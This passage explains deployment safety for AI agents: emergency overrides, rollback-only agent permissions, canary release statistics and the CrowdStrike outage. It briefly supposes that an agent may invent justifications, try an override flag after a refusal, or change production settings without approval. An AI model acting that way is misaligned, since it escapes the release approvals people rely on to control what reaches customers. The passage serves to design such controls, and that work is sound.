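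Telling engineers to use the override sparingly won't achieve much if the normal route takes a day. Joyner and colleagues recommend using the regular release system, "turned up to maximum", for emergencies. Engineers use the same tools for an urgent repair and only raise the limit on how quickly the repair spreads. They also get regular practice with the system they will need in an emergency.

Google built its tools for updating the operating system on its own machines around one update a month, and urgent security patches became a growing list of exceptions. It eventually made the speed of an update independent of its content, so that an urgent patch could use the normal tools.

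For the web shop, this would mean running the usual tests on an urgent repair and having a colleague on call who can approve it within minutes. The shop would then need the override only if the gate breaks or nobody answers.

An agent should not have access to the override. It can write a plausible justification for almost anything, and it may try the override flag after a refusal.

### Why an agent may roll back but not release

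Anthropic's *Closing the loop on metrics* continues the insurer's portal example with a release that goes wrong. Version 4f2c9e1 goes live at 13:52. It switches off a cache that kept each claim's status for 60 seconds, so every page view reaches an older system that accepts only 50 requests a second. At 14:00 a script finds that 1.9% of status requests are failing, compared with a 30-day average of 0.2%. The agent links the errors to the release and starts a rollback at 14:02. The previous version, 8c41d07, is live again at 14:04.

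The same agent could not have released a new version without the release manager's approved ticket. The release tool takes a version as its input, so whoever calls it chooses which version customers get. Anthropic gives the rollback tool no input, so it can only restore the version that was in production before. The team has also approved the rollback procedure in advance and rehearses it in staging, so the agent decides only when to use it.

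A script with no AI model in it helps determine when the agent acts. It compares each hourly reading with the average, using the standard deviation, a measure of how far readings usually stray from the average. If a reading is one standard deviation above the average, the script only logs it. At two, the agent may investigate but not change anything. At three, the agent may open a pull request or run the rollback. The 14:00 reading was 85 standard deviations above the average.

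Anthropic calculates that about one reading a month would exceed three standard deviations by chance, if the readings follow a bell curve. If that happened just after a healthy release, the agent might roll it back unnecessarily, and customers would usually only have to wait a little longer for a new feature. The agent writes up what it found, and any fix still goes through the normal review.

The script in the example runs once an hour, so if the release had gone out at 14:01, the errors might have continued until 15:00. The insurer could catch such errors sooner by also running the five-minute check from its staging job after production releases. Anthropic also doesn't specify what happens if the agent calls the rollback tool twice. The second call might install an even older version or bring back the faulty one, so the tool should block it until a person has reviewed the situation.

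### When going back is unsafe

A rollback restores the software but not the data. In *The AI-Native SDLC Playbook Stops at the Database*, Mashraki (2026) argues that Anthropic's playbook overlooks this. He has a commercial interest in the point because he develops Atlas, a tool for managing database changes, but the point is correct. If a release deletes the column that holds customers' delivery instructions, the web shop can reinstall the old version and re-create the column, but this won't bring the instructions back.

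A release can also make rollback unsafe without deleting anything. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a service that stores its records in one format, XML, and wants to change to another, JSON. If the new version writes JSON straight away, the old version can't read those records after a rollback. AWS therefore divides the change into two releases:

| Version | Formats it can read | Format it writes | Safe to go back to |
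|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | XML | XML | |
| V2 | XML and JSON | XML | V1 |
| V3 | XML and JSON | JSON | V2, but not V1 |

AWS usually waits a few days between V2 and V3, because it can't safely roll back to V1 after releasing V3. It also confirms that every server has V2 before releasing V3, since a server still on V1 couldn't read the new records.

The web shop can similarly start by releasing a version that no longer uses its column. It deletes the column only when it no longer expects to return to a version that needs it. Mashraki doubts that agents will follow this discipline unless something forces them to. The deletion is still irreversible, so a person should approve it separately, after checking that a backup can be restored.

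Rolling back can also reopen a security hole. Joyner and colleagues warn that an attacker may try to bring back a version with a known weakness. Automatic rollback could make this easier, because someone who can cause enough errors just after a security patch is installed might get the agent to remove the patch. One remedy they describe is a list of versions that the deployment system must not install.

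Approving rollback in advance is reasonable only while the previous version is still safe. The release manager could record on the change ticket whether it is, and if it is not, the rollback tool could stop and alert a person. Testing the rollback gives better evidence than someone's opinion. AWS installs the new version on about half the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then rolls it back, with simulated traffic throughout. The reason for such tests is that the state after a rollback may differ from the original state, according to a paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database quoted by Willison (2022).

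### Trying a release on a few customers

Some faults appear only in production, because staging has less data, less traffic and fewer customers who use the product in unusual ways. A canary release limits the damage by giving the new version to some users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls these users the canary and everyone else the control. If a release makes 20% of requests fail and the canary gets 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. A gradual release limits how far a fault spreads but, as Brooker (2022) points out, doesn't make the fault less likely. It works only if the team waits long enough between steps to notice the fault.

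How long is enough depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault at the web shop breaks 1 request in 1,000, independently each time. The chance that it appears at least once in n trial requests is:

```
P(at least one failure) = 1 − 0.999^n
```

| Trial requests | Chance that the fault appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If the shop gets 10,000 requests an hour and sends 5% to the canary, the canary will take four hours to receive 2,000 requests. About two of those will fail. Releasing to everyone at once would cause about 40 failures in the same time.

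However, one failure may not be enough to alert anybody. Suppose the old version also fails on 1 request in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. In 2,000 requests, the shop would expect two errors from a healthy release and four from the faulty one. A rule that rejects any release with four or more errors would reject about 14% of healthy releases and still accept the faulty one about 43% of the time. In 20,000 requests, the shop would expect about 20 errors from a healthy release and 40 from the faulty one, a much clearer difference. A gradual release can therefore catch severe faults quickly, but it needs a lot of traffic or a long time to catch rare ones.

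The comparison also has to be fair. Google advises comparing the canary with the control over the same period rather than with last week, because customers behave differently at different times. A trial at three in the morning would probably miss a fault that appears only under heavy load. The shop also needs to choose measures that would reveal a fault. If a release wrongly gives free delivery on orders above €5, every request still succeeds, so the error rate shows no problem. The shop would notice the mistake only by comparing what the two groups pay for delivery.

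A gradual release helps least with changes to a shared database. Mashraki imagines an agent adding a rule that no two customers may have the same email address. In a test database with 40 customers, this is almost instant. In production, the database locks the customer table for 90 seconds while it applies the rule, and nobody can log in. Sending only 5% of customers to the new version wouldn't help, because all customers are in the same table.

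There is little public evidence on how many incidents gradual release prevents. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The figure appears in *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, and Davidovich works at Waze.

### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its sensor, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. The company had not tried the update on a small group of computers first. No AI agent was involved.

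CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. New sensor code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second route was for Rapid Response Content, configuration data that specifies which behaviour the sensor looks for. A program called the Content Validator checked this data, but CrowdStrike did not release it gradually.

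CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the fault in detail. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed a value for it. The Content Validator also expected 21 values and let through a rule that required a particular value in that field. CrowdStrike released the rule on 19 July, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read the missing value.

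CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of rule in staging in March and had since released four such rules without trouble. It relied on that history and on the validator when it released the new rules. Its test evidence was therefore older than the change, as happens when an agent runs its tests and then makes another edit.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. The number of connected sensors did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

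A gradual release would very probably have caught this fault. The fault crashed whole computers rather than failing one request in 1,000, so releasing to a few hundred machines first would have revealed it within minutes.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of values and made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it. The company now tests every new rule, not just the first of each type. It releases new rules to a small group of machines first and then to successively larger groups, waiting at each step, and rolls them back if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where they receive the rules. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

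CrowdStrike used the faster route because attackers change their methods quickly, and a late detection rule leaves customers exposed. But it describes the July update as part of its regular operations. Unlike Google's override, the fast route was the normal way to release this kind of content. Releasing the update to a small group of machines an hour before the rest would have reduced customers' protection only slightly.

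Other companies make similar exceptions because changing a setting seems safer than changing code. Google reports that new program versions and configuration changes together trigger most of its incidents. AWS describes changing a single setting so that servers wait 10 seconds instead of 5 between signals that they are still running. Servers with the old setting would treat the updated ones as failed and disconnect from them.

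Like code, settings and data therefore need review, a test with the software that will read them, gradual release and a way to roll back. An urgent setting, such as one that moves customers away from a failing server, can go through these steps faster. If the insurer's agent can't release code but can edit production settings, it can still change what customers get without anyone's approval, so the insurer should also require an approved ticket for those edits.
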